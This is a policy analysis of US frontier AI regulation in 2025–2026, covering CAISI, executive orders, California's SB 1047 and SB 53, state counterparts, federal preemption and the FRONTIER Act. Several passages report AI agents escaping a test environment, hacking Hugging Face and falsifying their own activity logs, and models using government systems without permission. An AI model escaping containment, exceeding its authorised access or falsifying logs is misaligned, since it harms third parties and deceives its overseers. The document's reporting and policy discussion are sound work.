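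The same Associated Press story, printed in full in La Nación's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, described an institute with no permanent leader. Two former officials said the White House had recently asked the institute's staff to report informally to one of its offices. Critics worry that political appointees could soften findings to please the industry. Others think closeness to the president might bring the institute more money and attention. The White House could change the institute's position without asking Congress because no statute defines the institute's role, though members of the House have proposed one.

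### Trump's own order on AI testing

The order that prompted the pause, Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, dealt with the use of AI in cyberattacks. It gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency 60 days to develop classified tests of models' hacking abilities (Federal Register, *Executive Order 14409*, 2026). The director of the NSA decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners.

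The order gives CAISI no new duty. It doesn't name CAISI, and it requires the three lead agencies only to consult the Secretary of Commerce through the head of NIST. It also bars reading its section on frontier models as authorization for mandatory licensing or approval. The government therefore has less power to require testing than it had in 2023, although its interest in testing is now more specific.

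*Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (Ropes & Gray, 2026) calls the order the administration's "first direct engagement with pre-deployment evaluation" of frontier AI. The order may be the first at the presidential level, but CAISI had signed its agreements to do such evaluations a month earlier.

Some of the president's allies objected to sidelining the institute, which Biden's administration had founded. Republican senator Ted Budd of North Carolina sent the White House a letter asking it to let CAISI work alongside the NSA and publish its research where possible (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He defended the institute on grounds of competition with China and praised its public reports on security flaws in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

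### What a revoked policy leaves behind

Defenders of policy work can reply, with some justification, that a cancelled order is still useful if it leaves behind trained people, legal wording and habits that later governments use.

The evidence is strongest for expertise. In February 2025, a month after the revocation, the institute announced a partnership with Scale AI to develop tests. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reported that the partnership produced its first benchmark, DualChem, in October 2026, by which time the institute had been renamed twice. DualChem has 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. Scale ran it on roughly 30 frontier models and found that they usually answered even when they identified a question as possibly dangerous. The institute also held three workshops in 2025 on monitoring AI systems after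 release, and NIST (2026) published the findings. A new agency would have needed time to hire people who could do this work.

Biden's order also gave California's frontier AI law of 2025 its threshold of 10^26 operations. The state's lawmakers chose that number over the 10^25 that the EU had set for its strictest duties. This saved them an argument about where to set the threshold, but deciding what a company above it must do is harder.

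It is harder to show that the order created lasting expectations. In January 2026 Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told Congress that CAISI would benefit from more resources, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, and OpenAI later asked for the same. By then companies were used to government testing. But the administration's interest in testing grew sharply only after an announcement by Anthropic in April 2026. According to *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models*, the company said its Claude Mythos Preview model could exploit flaws in major operating systems by itself. Officials would probably have wanted tests by then even if Biden had never signed the order. CAISI already existed, which may have let them start sooner, but they gave the classified work to the NSA.

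The government also returned to compulsory reporting, at least in name. Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) report in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* that a White House task force declared in October 2026 that AI companies must disclose and fix security incidents involving their models. The immediate cause was Anthropic's disclosure that its models had used government systems without permission, so the mandate is weak evidence of Biden's influence. It also may not bind anyone, because the task force specified no way to enforce it and no penalty for ignoring it, according to Aydogan (2026) in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*.

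## California's frontier AI law and its counterparts in New York and Illinois

In February 2024, while Biden's order was still in force, California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, a much more demanding bill. It would have forbidden frontier developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. A year later he signed SB 53, a narrower bill by Wiener, which took effect on 1 January 2026. New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws.

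These laws are more durable than an executive order because a new governor can't cancel a statute on the first day in office. They also didn't take especially long. SB 53 took effect a little under a year after Wiener introduced it, and about 23 months after he introduced the earlier SB 1047. It is less clear whether the laws make developers do anything they would rather not do.

### SB 1047 and the veto

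SB 1047 would have required developers to have cybersecurity safeguards, a way to shut the whole system down and reasonable measures against critical harm before they started training a covered model, according to *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis prepared for legislators by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Developers would also have had to assess the model before releasing it. A new state body, the Board of Frontier Models, would have set standards for auditors and updated the rules on which models the law covered. Companies that rent out large computing clusters would have had to check whether a customer meant to train a covered model.

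The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action campaigned for the bill, and in their joint statement, *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), they called the veto a setback for responsible AI development around the world. OpenAI and much of Silicon Valley opposed the bill, according to Gluck's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill* (2024). The state's Chamber of Commerce said in a statement published by CalChamber that the bill would have stifled innovation and endangered California's place as the world's centre for it. Eight of California's members of Congress wrote to Newsom calling the dangers "hypothetical", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. Even so, the State Assembly passed the bill by a wide margin on 28 August, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom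 vetoes bill SB 1047*.

In his *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) agreed with Wiener that California couldn't wait for an AI catastrophe before acting, and he thought a law for California alone might be justified if Congress did nothing. His main complaint was that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. He wrote that this might give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialized models could turn out to be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to large models even for basic uses, and he asked for rules based on evidence about what AI systems can do.

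SB 53 addresses only some of Newsom's objections to SB 1047. He commissioned a group of experts to gather the evidence, and Wiener based the new bill on their June 2025 report. But SB 53 has the same computing threshold as SB 1047, and most of its duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so the objection that SB 1047 ignored smaller developers applies to SB 53 too. This suggests that Newsom changed his mind more because of how much the two bills required than because of which developers they covered.

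### What was lost between the two bills

The committee's analysis describes most of SB 1047's terms. The bill's official digest, on LegiPlex, gives its audit rules, and the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) describes its liability rules. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the text of the later law.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (in force 2026) |
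|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, with most duties only above $500 million in annual revenue |
| Safety plan | A protocol in place before training, with reasonable measures against critical harm | A published framework, which the developer writes and must follow |
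| Testing | An assessment before release, and no release if the risk is unreasonable | A public summary of the assessments that the developer's own framework calls for |
| Shutdown | The ability to shut down the whole system | No requirement |
| Liability | The attorney general could sue over harm or an imminent threat to public safety | The attorney general can sue over missing documents, false statements, unreported incidents or a broken framework |
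| Audits | An outside audit every year from 2026 | No requirement, but the framework must describe the developer's use of outside assessors |
| Incident reports | To the attorney general within 72 hours | To the state's emergency office within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Whistleblowers | Protection for employees who report breaches | Protection for employees whose job concerns the risk of critical incidents |
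| Maximum penalty | 10 per cent of the computing cost of training, or 30 per cent for repeat offences | $1 million per violation |

The gap between the penalties in SB 1047 and SB 53 grows with the cost of training the model. For a model that took $1 billion of computing to train, SB 1047 would have allowed a fine of up to $100 million for a first offence. SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation, which is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for the smallest company that counts as a large developer. A company could be fined for several violations, but it would take many before the fines cost more than delaying a major release.

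The ban on releasing an unreasonably dangerous model was the greater loss, because it would have let the state overrule a developer's judgment about its own model, at least in principle. Under SB 53, a company can publish an alarming assessment and release the model the same day, unless its own framework forbids it.

Early drafts of SB 53 still contained some of what disappeared. The committee's analysis lists the changes that legislators made to satisfy opponents. They dropped independent audits, which would have started in 2030, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. They raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, and limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm. *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) likewise attributed the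 weakening to technology industry lobbying.

Anthropic supported SB 53, while OpenAI and Meta lobbied against it, according to Maginative's *Gov. Newsom Signs SB 53, Establishing AI Safety Reporting Requirements*. Several trade associations opposed the bill, either outright or unless legislators amended it. The Senate gave the bill final approval by 29 votes to 8 on 13 September 2025 (LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025)), and Newsom signed it on 29 September, exactly a year after his veto.

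### What SB 53 adds to voluntary promises

Most of the largest developers were publishing safety frameworks before California required them to. The law's findings describe such frameworks as established industry practice but state that not every developer's reporting is consistent or sufficient. A large developer must now explain, among other things, how it decides that a model is dangerous, how it protects the model's weights and how it handles risks from using the model inside the company. According to the committee's analysis, the law doesn't set a standard for any of this.

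The main change is that a developer must keep the promises in its framework. A company that ignores its framework now risks a fine as well as the bad publicity it would have risked in 2025. However, it can drop a promise by rewriting the framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law may even favour vague frameworks, since precise promises are easier to break.

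SB 53 does very little to force safety methods on unwilling developers (*r* in the model at the start), because a company that doesn't want to use a method needn't promise to. But it makes developers somewhat more likely to keep using methods they adopted voluntarily. That could matter when a developer adopts a safeguard while competitive pressure is low and later wants to drop it quietly during a race.

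Other duties go further beyond what companies had promised. Large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months. They must give employees who work on these risks an anonymous way to raise concerns, and they can't punish those employees for going to the attorney general. The law also bars frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except in good faith and on reasonable grounds.

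California has few ways to find out whether a company is complying. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) points out that enforcement depends on press reports, tips from whistleblowers and the attorney general's own suspicions. The advocacy group also quotes Newsom's verdict that the bill "does a little, not enough". Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) similarly describes the law as making companies disclose their intentions, whereas safety would require them to demonstrate capabilities and have their compliance verified.

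Defenders of the law reply that disclosure is a sensible place to start. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, explains that legislators may entrench bad rules if they act too early and may leave the public exposed if they wait. SB 53 is supposed to help by producing evidence for later laws. The Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* defends the law's narrowness because experts haven't agreed on standards for dangerous behaviour that a stricter law could enforce. This is the forum argument that regulation needs a known safety method to mandate, but here it supports a law that makes companies disclose what they know.

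### The first year of enforcement

By early December 2026, California had announced no penalty under SB 53, though there had been at least one public allegation. In September the Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed that OpenAI may have broken the law when it released its Astra models. OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including one on the danger of losing control of a model, and the group said it hadn't done so (Forlini 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). Whether or not the allegation is correct, it shows how a company's failure to keep its own commitments can be a possible offence under SB 53.

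A more serious test had come in July, when OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, a deputy director of the Office of Emergency Services said that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, as Mission Local recounts. The law recognises only four kinds of critical safety incident:

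- someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury
- a catastrophic risk leads to actual harm, where "catastrophic" refers to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident
- a developer loses control of a model and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk

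Nobody reported deaths, injuries or a billion dollars of damage from the attack, so the first three didn't apply. The fourth is more debatable. According to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, the agents had falsified parts of their own activity logs. They did so during a test of hacking ability, which isn't obviously the same as a test designed to elicit deception. An official could therefore have argued that OpenAI had to report the attack if it showed a materially greater catastrophic risk. The office didn't take that view, and a spokesperson told Mission Local that the law isn't meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company.

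The September 2025 amendments probably contributed to this result, since they narrowed some categories to incidents that cause harm. A regulator would want to hear about an escape that hurts nobody, because the next one may be worse. Mission Local reported that SB 53 didn't cover the later disclosures of unauthorised access by other companies' agents either.

Developers may have filed reports about incidents the public doesn't know of. Reports to the office are exempt from the state's public records law, and the office's first anonymised summary isn't due until 1 January 2027. Legislators have had trouble finding out too. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, told the August hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53.

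The attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack on 16 November, but the title page of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, both much older than SB 53. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reported that he wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them. SB 53's enforcement section, by contrast, provides only for fines.

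### Would SB 1047 have worked better?

Wiener told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face attack. A former OpenAI employee estimated, very roughly, that the bill would have put state AI policy two years ahead. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, one of the groups behind the bill, said it could have led to mandatory audits and further measures against losing control of a model.

The case for audits is the most convincing of these. OpenAI chose to have METR and Redwood Research investigate the attack, but it let them examine only 18 days of activity, although it had noticed irregularities as early as May. They also agreed not to judge its safeguards or its response. SB 1047 would have made such limits harder to negotiate, because developers would have had to hire an outside auditor every year from 2026 and the attorney general could have demanded the unredacted report.

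An auditor might not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. An annual inspection can miss a flaw that appears a month later, and the auditor would have checked compliance with a bill meant mainly to prevent mass death and attacks on public infrastructure, which are far more severe than this attack was. Newsom's office answered Mission Local by pointing to SB 53, which it said was designed to be updated as threats changed.

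In August 2026, OpenAI asked California to update its law to require monitoring of frontier models during training and testing, so that developers notice when a model might break through another company's security (Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). OpenAI had opposed both of Wiener's bills, so this is a considerable reversal. But the rule would address the kind of failure OpenAI had just suffered in public, so the request isn't good evidence that the company would accept rules on dangers it hasn't yet faced.

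### New York, Illinois and California's audit laws

When Newsom signed SB 53, he called it a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. New York's legislature had already passed its own bill, the RAISE Act by Assemblyman Alex Bores, but Governor Kathy Hochul hadn't signed it. MultiState (2025), a firm that tracks state legislation, predicted that Newsom's signature would give her political cover and that she might request amendments to bring the bill closer to California's law.

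Both predictions came true. Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after the legislature agreed to amendments modelled largely on SB 53. New York had moved from a stricter bill to a weaker law in one year, a change that took California two. The version legislators first passed banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm and allowed fines of up to $10 million, or $30 million for repeat violations. The amended act has no such ban and caps fines at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

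The RAISE Act is still stricter than SB 53 in some ways. Both laws require large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, but the RAISE Act gives them only 72 hours to report a safety incident, instead of 15 days. It also creates an office in New York's Department of Financial Services to oversee these developers. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, about 22 months after Bores introduced it.

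Illinois followed with SB 315, signed in July 2026. Its most important addition is a requirement that large developers undergo an independent audit every year from 2028. SB 1047 would have required the same audits from 2026, so the veto and the compromises after it will have delayed them by two years, even if Illinois keeps to its schedule.

In September 2026, Newsom signed two more California AI bills. SB 813, by Senator Jerry McNerney, sets up a framework for independent audits to check whether AI systems comply with state law. AB 1405, by Bauer-Kahan, creates a public register of AI auditors and standards for their independence and integrity. CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* presents the laws as a way to stop companies from being the only judges of their own technology. But as the article describes them, the laws set rules for auditors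 and don't require developers to hire one or set fines for those that don't. They may still be useful groundwork, since a state needs competent auditors before it orders audits, or the resulting certificates will be worthless.

Newsom also signed an executive order that autumn calling for research into a "kill switch" for rogue AI agents, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. Two years earlier, he had vetoed a bill that would have required developers to be able to shut down their models.

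### Weak laws or a series of steps?

A sceptic could conclude from this history that a state can pass an AI law quickly only if the law requires very little. Industry defeated the bill that would have constrained it and accepted one that mostly required it to publish what it was already publishing. New York's bill also lost its strongest provision. Then, when a frontier developer's agents attacked another company, the officials in charge of SB 53 concluded that the developer hadn't needed to tell them.

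Supporters see the laws as a series of steps. California made safety frameworks mandatory, New York shortened the deadline for reporting incidents and created an office to supervise developers, and Illinois added outside audits. Wiener predicted in February 2026 that audits might return to California under its next governor, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). Legislators made progress on audits sooner than that, although the summer's incidents probably helped.

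The second reading is right about the direction, since each state added a duty, and an auditor with legal backing could make it much harder for a company to ignore its own framework. But the new duties concern reporting and checking. Neither California nor New York has restored the power to stop the release of a dangerous model, the change a sceptic about policy would most need to see. The strongest additions are also still to come, and someone who expects dangerous AI before 2028 can't count on Illinois's audits.

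The three states' frontier AI laws may also never take full effect, because SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it, and Congress is considering a bill that would replace all three laws with federal rules (Saxena, 2026, in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). A later version of the bill would override only state laws weaker than the federal one, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

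## The fight in Washington over overriding state AI laws

A single act of Congress could preempt, or override, the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois. Technology companies have pressed for something like this since 2025. They say one national rule would be easier to follow than fifty, while critics suspect they also expect it to be weaker. By early December 2026, members of Congress had tried to put preemption into a budget bill, a defence bill and a bipartisan AI bill, and Trump had ordered his officials to challenge state laws without waiting for Congress. No federal statute had yet overridden the state laws or imposed safety duties on frontier developers.

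### Two attempts to use larger bills

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill containing a moratorium that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Republicans chose a budget bill because the Senate can pass one by simple majority, under a procedure called reconciliation, while most bills need 60 of its 100 votes to end debate. The moratorium would have suspended state laws without replacing them with federal rules, and some Republican governors joined Democrats in opposing it. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas tried to save it by tying it to broadband funding, and then by agreeing with a Republican critic, Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, to cut it to five years, but Blackburn withdrew from the deal. On 1 July the Senate removed the moratorium by 99 votes to 1, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*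 (2026).

The tally shows that hardly any senators wanted to be seen defending preemption after it had lost, not that 99 of them opposed it. Cruz himself voted for removal once the deal had collapsed.

That autumn, Republican leaders in the House considered adding preemption to the defence bill. Congress passes one every year, and few members will vote against it over an unrelated clause. But members of both parties also resisted this attempt, and the leaders left the clause out in December.

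### Pressure without a statute

Trump then acted alone, signing Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. The order required the attorney general to set up a task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws in court. It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of a federal broadband programme, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

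An executive order can't cancel a state law. The task force has to persuade a judge that a law violates the Constitution or conflicts with a federal statute, and Congress has passed hardly any statutes about AI. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, raised this objection within days of the order. Colorado's attorney general threatened to sue, and the attorneys general of 22 states and the District of Columbia objected separately, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

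In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed another approach, asking for comments on a policy statement under which federal regulation would override laws like Colorado's AI Act wherever they conflict. Butler's group replied that the commission has no authority to preempt state law. By the end of November, neither the task force nor the commission's theory had led to a court ruling.

The administration had more success with pressure than with law. In Utah, Republican state representative Doug Fiefia proposed a bill much like California's, with an added duty to protect children from chatbots. It cleared a House committee without dissent. On 12 February 2026 the White House wrote to the state Senate majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable", and the bill died in the Senate (Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*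 (2026)). Four months later Fiefia won a primary against a sitting state senator with 69.5 per cent of the vote and plans to bring the bill back.

Colorado replaced its AI Act with a weaker law in May, before any court had ruled on lawsuits from the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI. The lawsuits may have made the legislature act sooner, but the state had already postponed the original act in 2025, so some of its politicians had doubts before the federal government intervened.

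### A trade between safety rules and preemption

The Great American AI Act, a 269-page draft of June 2026, offered safety advocates federal safety requirements in return for preemption. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican with a master's degree in AI, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, wrote the draft. It would have stopped states from regulating how companies build AI models, but not how people use them. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have had to publish a safety plan and admit licensed auditors every six months. The draft would also have established the government's AI testing institute in law and given it $100 million a year, several times its existing budget. Both the new duties and the freeze on state laws would have expired after three years unless Congress renewed them.

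House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Industry, civil society and labour groups also opposed it, for different reasons (Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026)). The head of the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, rejected any deal that limited the states' power to act (MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*). In a joint letter, 203 state lawmakers predicted that technology companies would use the freeze to get state laws struck down in court.

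The freeze extended well beyond frontier safety. Saxena reported that Trahan's office said it would also cover a California law that requires developers to summarise their training data, and parts of another on labelling AI-generated content.

In *Congress Should Do Something*, the lawyer Bullock (2026) called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety anyone had proposed, but thought it would do more harm than good because it overrode so many state laws.

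### What the FRONTIER Act would require

Obernolte and Trahan responded by moving the safety rules into a separate bill with much narrower preemption. They introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026 with two more Republicans and two more Democrats, as announced in Office of Rep. Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). The text in U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) has three tiers, and each tier also carries the duties of the tiers above it in this table:

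| Developer | Threshold | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Has trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report with each new model, and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large frontier | Over three years, more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Publish and follow a safety framework, undergo a yearly independent audit, register with the Commerce Department and disclose major owners |
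| Very large frontier | Over three years, more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Hire a government-licensed assessor, who judges at least every six months whether the company's safeguards are adequate |

The yearly audit checks whether a company has followed its own framework. The licensed assessor judges whether the framework is good enough, which none of the state laws requires. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would also set minimum requirements for frameworks, so it would be harder to comply with a vague one than it is in California.

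The bill would require developers to report losing control of a model even if nobody is hurt, whereas California's law requires a report only if the loss of control causes death or injury. A developer would therefore probably have had to report the July attack on Hugging Face. The LessWrong post *Congress moves at tech pace* noted that the sponsors had also cut the reporting deadline from 15 days in the June draft to 72 hours.

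Breaking these rules could cost $1 million per violation, and each day counts as a new violation. A breach that lasted a year could cost $365 million, about 22 per cent of annual revenue for a company that only just counts as very large. The penalty for failing to register is $10,000 a day.

The bill also gives the Secretary of Commerce a power that California and New York gave up, which is to suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that the Secretary finds presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". An assessor who discovers such a risk must refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours. The first order lasts up to 45 days. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it on fresh findings. Violating an order can bring a fine of $10 million a day and, if wilful, ten years in prison. On paper, this would raise *r* in the model at the start considerably, since an official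 could stop a developer who refused to use a known safeguard.

Several provisions weaken this. The Secretary is a political appointee who may ignore the Under Secretary's advice. Federal officials, including the president, could restrict a model on these grounds only through the emergency section. A company must answer an assessor's recommendations within two weeks, but the bill doesn't itself require it to carry them out.

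The standard for adequate safeguards is also loose, because it requires only that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model has a one per cent chance of causing $10 trillion in damage. Its expected harm is $100 billion, so an assessor who expected $200 billion in benefits could approve it, even though the company would collect much of the benefit and strangers would bear most of the risk.

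The Under Secretary could raise the threshold of 10^26 operations but not lower it. If researchers learn to train dangerous models with less computing power, the law will not cover them. Newsom made a similar complaint about SB 1047.

### What would happen to the state laws

The FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: disclosure about catastrophic risks, outside audits and incident reports. Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the existing California, New York and Illinois laws as the clause's targets, despite the word "new". States could still apply their general laws to AI companies, regulate people who use AI and protect children.

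This narrower clause won over some critics of the June draft. Nat Purser, who had worried about the earlier version, called the bill the strongest AI safety proposal so far and praised its preemption clause and audits in a statement reproduced by Capitol Releases. But the sponsors had also removed the three-year limit. In December, Fiefia was still attacking a three-year freeze, arguing that "three years is a lifetime in AI", yet the override in the introduced bill would last until Congress repealed it.

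After the November elections, Trahan began rewriting the clause. On 19 November she released a summary that proposed "floor preemption", under which stricter state laws would survive. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that the new version would also require more incident reports and add audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors with little human involvement. Obernolte hadn't agreed to the changes, and Trahan might proceed without him. By the end of November, she hadn't released the full text.

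A federal floor would suit the states better than the companies. If California could keep adding duties, companies would still face different rules in different places, and they would not get the uniform rules that were the main thing they hoped to gain from a federal law. Someone would also have to decide whether a state law is stricter than the federal one. Illinois might demand better audits but allow slower incident reports, for example, and a company could argue for years about how to weigh one against the other.

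### Why Congress passes so little

The June draft covered research funding, cybersecurity, schools and workforce training as well as frontier safety. As a single bill, it would have gone to as many as eight House committees, each able to delay it. If each committee independently had an 80 per cent chance of approving it in time, the chance that all eight would do so is about 17 per cent. The sponsors therefore split the draft into 11 bills for separate committees, alongside the FRONTIER Act.

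Splitting the legislation helped at first. The House Science Committee voted 29 to 0 for an AI security bill with an amendment by Obernolte. By September all 11 bills had cleared the committee, but none had reached the floor. "It is a frustratingly slow process," Obernolte said. Unanimous support in committee doesn't guarantee a bill a floor vote, because the majority's leaders decide what reaches the floor. Representative Sam Liccardo and 106 other Democrats asked Speaker Mike Johnson to cancel a recess and hold votes on AI safeguards.

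The FRONTIER Act went to two committees, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* listed it as pending in the first, Energy and Commerce. In September, Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a vote on a combined package in December. Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that hasn't passed when the new Congress meets in January 2027.

A bill that passes the House can still be blocked in the Senate or vetoed by the president. Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate in November, which gives them control of the committees and of which bills come to a vote. But they need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that end debate on most bills, and 11 to override a veto if every senator votes. Trump might well veto a bill that sets minimum standards and lets states go further, since the White House asked in March 2026 for a "minimally burdensome national standard".

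Committees also protect their jurisdiction whichever party is in charge. Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become Speaker, had left open the possibility of a special House panel on AI, but some of the incoming Democratic chairs lobbied against it because it would take work away from their committees.

When Congress is gridlocked, existing law stays in place. In 2023, that left frontier developers with almost no duties specific to AI. Once states began to pass AI laws, gridlock also helped keep Congress from overriding them, and preemption failed for some of the same reasons that federal safety rules did. The second step of the argument for technical work lists both gridlock and preemption as obstacles, but each makes the other less likely. A sceptic can fairly reply that the surviving state laws require little of developers.

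The elections may make a bargain easier by giving industry a reason to fear a stricter bill. Landes reports in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed pausing development of systems above 10^25 operations until a federal review process exists, with up to 20 years in prison for violations. Their bills have little chance of becoming law under Trump, but they make the FRONTIER Act look moderate. A new House caucus on AI safety, with Republican and Democratic co-chairs, already has more than two dozen members.

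People who follow the negotiations doubt that a federal law will pass soon. On a panel on 1 December, Butler said he didn't expect a bill to be signed within a year, and Fiefia wasn't confident that Congress could pass a comprehensive one in that time. Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, expected some federal action but questioned how comprehensive it would be (Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

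Even a law signed in December 2027 would take time to work. Under the FRONTIER Act's current schedule, the emergency power would not be delayed, but companies would have until December 2028 to publish their frameworks. If the government took its full 180 days to write rules for assessors and then licensed the first one immediately, the largest developers would have until about mid-2029 to hire one, three years after the June draft.

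### How an industry captures its regulator

Gridlock explains why bills stall, but not why the ones that pass tend to be mild. The usual explanation is regulatory capture. In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler described it as an exchange in which politicians can offer a company subsidies or protection from new competitors, and the company can offer campaign money and votes in return.

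The public usually loses this exchange because each person has little at stake. Suppose a rule would cost five companies $200 million each and benefit 300 million people by $10 each. The public would gain three times what the companies would lose. Yet each company has good reason to spend millions on defeating the rule, while hardly anyone would spend an afternoon defending it for $10.

AI fits this pattern in two ways. First, a few developers would bear most of the cost of frontier rules, and they have enormous amounts of money to spend. Second, they know far more about their models than any official does. A legislator who wants to know whether a safeguard is practical may need to ask the company that would have to install it. The government's own testing institute has had a small budget and no power to demand answers.

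*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) draws on interviews with 17 AI policy experts about this influence. Their main worry was that regulatory capture would leave the United States with weak regulation or none. Fifteen described agenda-setting, in which companies influence which problems policymakers discuss. Thirteen mentioned direct advocacy, ten mentioned industry's influence on academics, and nine described companies managing the information that policymakers receive. The interviews are good evidence about the methods companies use, but they can't show how often those methods change a law.

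The CCIA's case for preemption is an example of the last of those methods. In November 2025 its chief economist estimated that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, including $561 billion in extra tax revenue he expected from faster adoption of AI. The estimate rests on the group's own assumptions, but a legislator who has no other figure may repeat it anyway.

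OpenAI's reported spending on federal lobbying grew quickly, from $260,000 in 2023 to $1.76 million in 2024 and about $3 million in 2025. Meta, which lobbies on many subjects besides AI, reported about $26 million in 2025. Election spending is much larger. Leading the Future, a political group that supports candidates who favour light national rules over state ones, said it raised $125 million in 2025. Its main funders are the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which backs candidates who want stronger safeguards.

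### Votes the industry lost

If companies controlled AI policy, they should have won preemption by now. The Senate rejected the moratorium even though the president and Republican leaders in both chambers supported the companies. The industry also lost in Connecticut, where Governor Ned Lamont signed a broad AI bill that the CCIA had opposed in committee and asked him to veto. Election spending didn't produce a Congress that is obviously friendlier to preemption either. In an NBC exit poll in November, more than half of voters said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice of candidate. But Leading the Future backs candidates from both parties, so we can't judge from the Democratic victory how well its money worked.

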